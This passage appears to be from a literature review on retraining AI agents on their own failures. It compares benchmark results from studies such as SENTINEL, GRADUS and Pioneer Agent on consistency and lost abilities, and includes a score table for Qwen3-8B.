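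Few studies have measured consistency after failure-directed training. The most relevant is *SENTINEL* (2026), which trains a small Qwen model to handle customer-service requests for an online shop. One component summarizes the model's recurring mistakes, another writes new tasks that provoke them, and the model trains on those tasks with reinforcement learning. Average success on the retail part of τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, rose from 66.4% to 74.9%. The trained model also had better pass^k scores, which measure consistency, than one trained in the same way on general synthetic tasks. Most work in this field lacks such a comparison, and this one is the best evidence so far that targeting failures can improve consistency. But the training tasks and the test came from the same retail setting, so the result doesn't extend to new kinds of input.

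*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) presents a loop in which an agent learns from repairing its own mistakes. On the 161 tasks of the Claw-Eval benchmark, the share it solved at least once in three runs rose from 73.9% to 80.7% (11 more tasks), and the share it solved in all three rose from 51.6% to 64.6% (21 more tasks). An average score would have combined the gains in solvability and consistency.

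An agent can also improve a lot without any search for its failures. *GRADUS* (Ping, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks that cover as many of an environment's rules, and combinations of rules, as possible. For example, an airline's refund policy leads to different tasks depending on the ticket class and the time since booking. Training on these tasks raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from 59% to 89% on τ²-Bench. The figure isn't comparable with SENTINEL's, which comes from a smaller model and only one part of the benchmark. Still, tasks with broad coverage would be a tougher control than random tasks and would avoid the skewed mix of questions that Kaushik and colleagues found.

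Evidence on lost abilities is a little better. LoopTool's tests outside tool calling found no clear damage, and its small decline after round four was within sampling error. Harmon, who studied training in general rather than failure-directed training, found that instruction-trained models forgot little after small amounts of further training, with mixed effects after larger amounts.

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repairs a deployed model by retraining it on corrected failures, similar-looking cases with different answers, and some of its old training data. To check for lost abilities, the system tests the new model on questions the old one answered correctly, and rejects the new model if it gets more than two wrong. In one case, a second round of repairs lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 98.5%, and the system went back to the earlier version.

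On a trivia test, the carelessly retrained model finished 43 points behind the model trained with the other method, but it had fallen by less than one point since its first version. The paper's summary wrongly describes this gap as a drop of up to 43 points caused by careless retraining. A more useful experiment gave every method correct answers, so only the choice of training examples differed. The test had 572 mathematics questions, some of them "noisy", with typing errors, distractions or misleading changes.

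| Training of Qwen3-8B | Noisy questions (%) | Clean questions (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 66.3 | 56.6 |
| All logged requests, 40% of them corrupted | 55.1 | 76.9 | 64.4 |
| The same approach, plus random clean examples | 58.6 | 81.7 | 68.5 |
| Clean examples only | 62.6 | 82.5 | 71.2 |
| Pioneer Agent | 61.7 | 86.2 | 72.2 |

Pioneer Agent scored much higher than the model trained on everything, so filtering out corrupted requests clearly helped. It beat the model trained only on clean examples by one point, or about six questions. On the noisy questions, which resemble the failures it was meant to repair, it scored slightly lower than the model trained without any noisy questions.
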